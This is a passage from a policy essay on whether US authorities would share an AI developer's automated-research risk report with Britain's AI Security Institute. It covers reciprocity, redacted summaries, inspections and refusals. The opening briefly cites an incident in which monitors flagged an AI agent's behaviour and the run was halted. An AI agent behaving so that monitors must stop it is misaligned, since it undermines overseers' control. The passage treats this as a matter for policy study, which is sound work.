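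Even six hours may be too slow to help stop the agents. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, its monitors flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company ended the run after another two and a half hours. A British official would have heard only after the run had ended. The notice would still let the NCSC check whether the agent had reached any British systems.

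### Allies with AI companies of their own

Calder might fear that Britain will use the report to help its own AI industry. A list of permitted uses makes this a breach of the agreement. UK AISI could also choose readers with no financial interest in Calder's competitors and bar them from working for those competitors for a year or two. But a breach would be hard to detect. If a British minister put more money into automated research six months later, nobody could prove that the report was the reason.

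Reciprocity gives Britain a stronger motive not to misuse Calder's report, because it would stop receiving others if it did. UK AISI would send CAISI its own findings on American models and whatever British law let it share about research in Britain, including Google DeepMind's. The United States would also gain, because allies are well placed to help it track AI progress abroad. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should do this as well as track progress at home.

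This should be enough for the summary, and probably for the fifteen pages, but it isn't enough for the annex. A training method could be worth more to a country than years of good relations with CAISI, so Calder should normally refuse to share it. Reciprocity also works poorly with most of the network's members because they have little to trade.

### Summaries that leave out what matters

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. In the private version, its central estimate was just under twice as fast, but it accepted that the true figure might be higher. METR, which drew on the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic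 risks were low but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An ally with only the public version would have been more reassured than METR was.

An outsider who has read everything can at least warn other readers about such gaps. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. But METR had kept the right to disclose the removals, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

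Calder's summary should come with a similar statement from someone who has compared it with the full report. One of the auditors that American developers have promised to hire could do this. The auditor's instructions would need to say exactly what to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 report, noted the report's heavy reliance on non-public evidence but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

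If UK AISI doubted the report itself, CAISI could invite it to a joint inspection. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes a precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The host country could first inspect the aircraft to check that it carried only the agreed sensors. Similarly, Calder could examine the inspectors' software before they ran it on a random sample of research records, and the software would report only agreed totals.

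*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) mentions a proposal to audit the use of computing power by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, but a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run.

Inspection depends on Calder's cooperation, which may not last. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR's assessment of Anthropic was meant to check how much computing power the company devotes to safety, but that this check was dropped midway. Even complete access would not always settle the question. Bot Mutiny reports that, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. UK AISI should expect similar uncertainty from Calder's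 report, even if nothing is left out.

### A home government that still refuses

The White House could halt the arrangement immediately by telling CAISI to share nothing with Britain. A duty to give reasons would make this less likely. If CAISI withheld a report, it would have to tell UK AISI within ten working days that the report existed, say whether the obstacle was the law, the developer or national security, and set a date to reconsider. It would also have to offer a shorter version or explain why it could not. The 1946 intelligence agreement contained a simpler form of this duty. Either side could withhold a method but had to notify the other.

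Giving reasons for a refusal helps officials who want to cooperate. If Calder has objected to page nine, UK AISI can ask for the other fourteen pages. A written refusal also gives British ministers something specific to raise in Washington. They may not currently know which rule American officials are applying. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had completed its voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not published it.

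But a determined government can cite national security every time it refuses, or conceal that it has a report. Britain could retaliate by withholding its own findings, though this would leave both countries less safe. It could also ask Calder directly, but the Commerce Department can block that with a letter. Developers might argue for sharing, and OpenAI mentions coordination with international partners in its blueprint for federal AI rules, but developers cannot overrule the White House.

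None of these replies is sufficient, because a non-binding arrangement cannot make an unwilling government share a report, and the United States seems unlikely to sign a binding one. Britain would still need its own tests of American models, staff who can estimate from public evidence how fast research is speeding up, and defences that don't depend on a warning from the United States.
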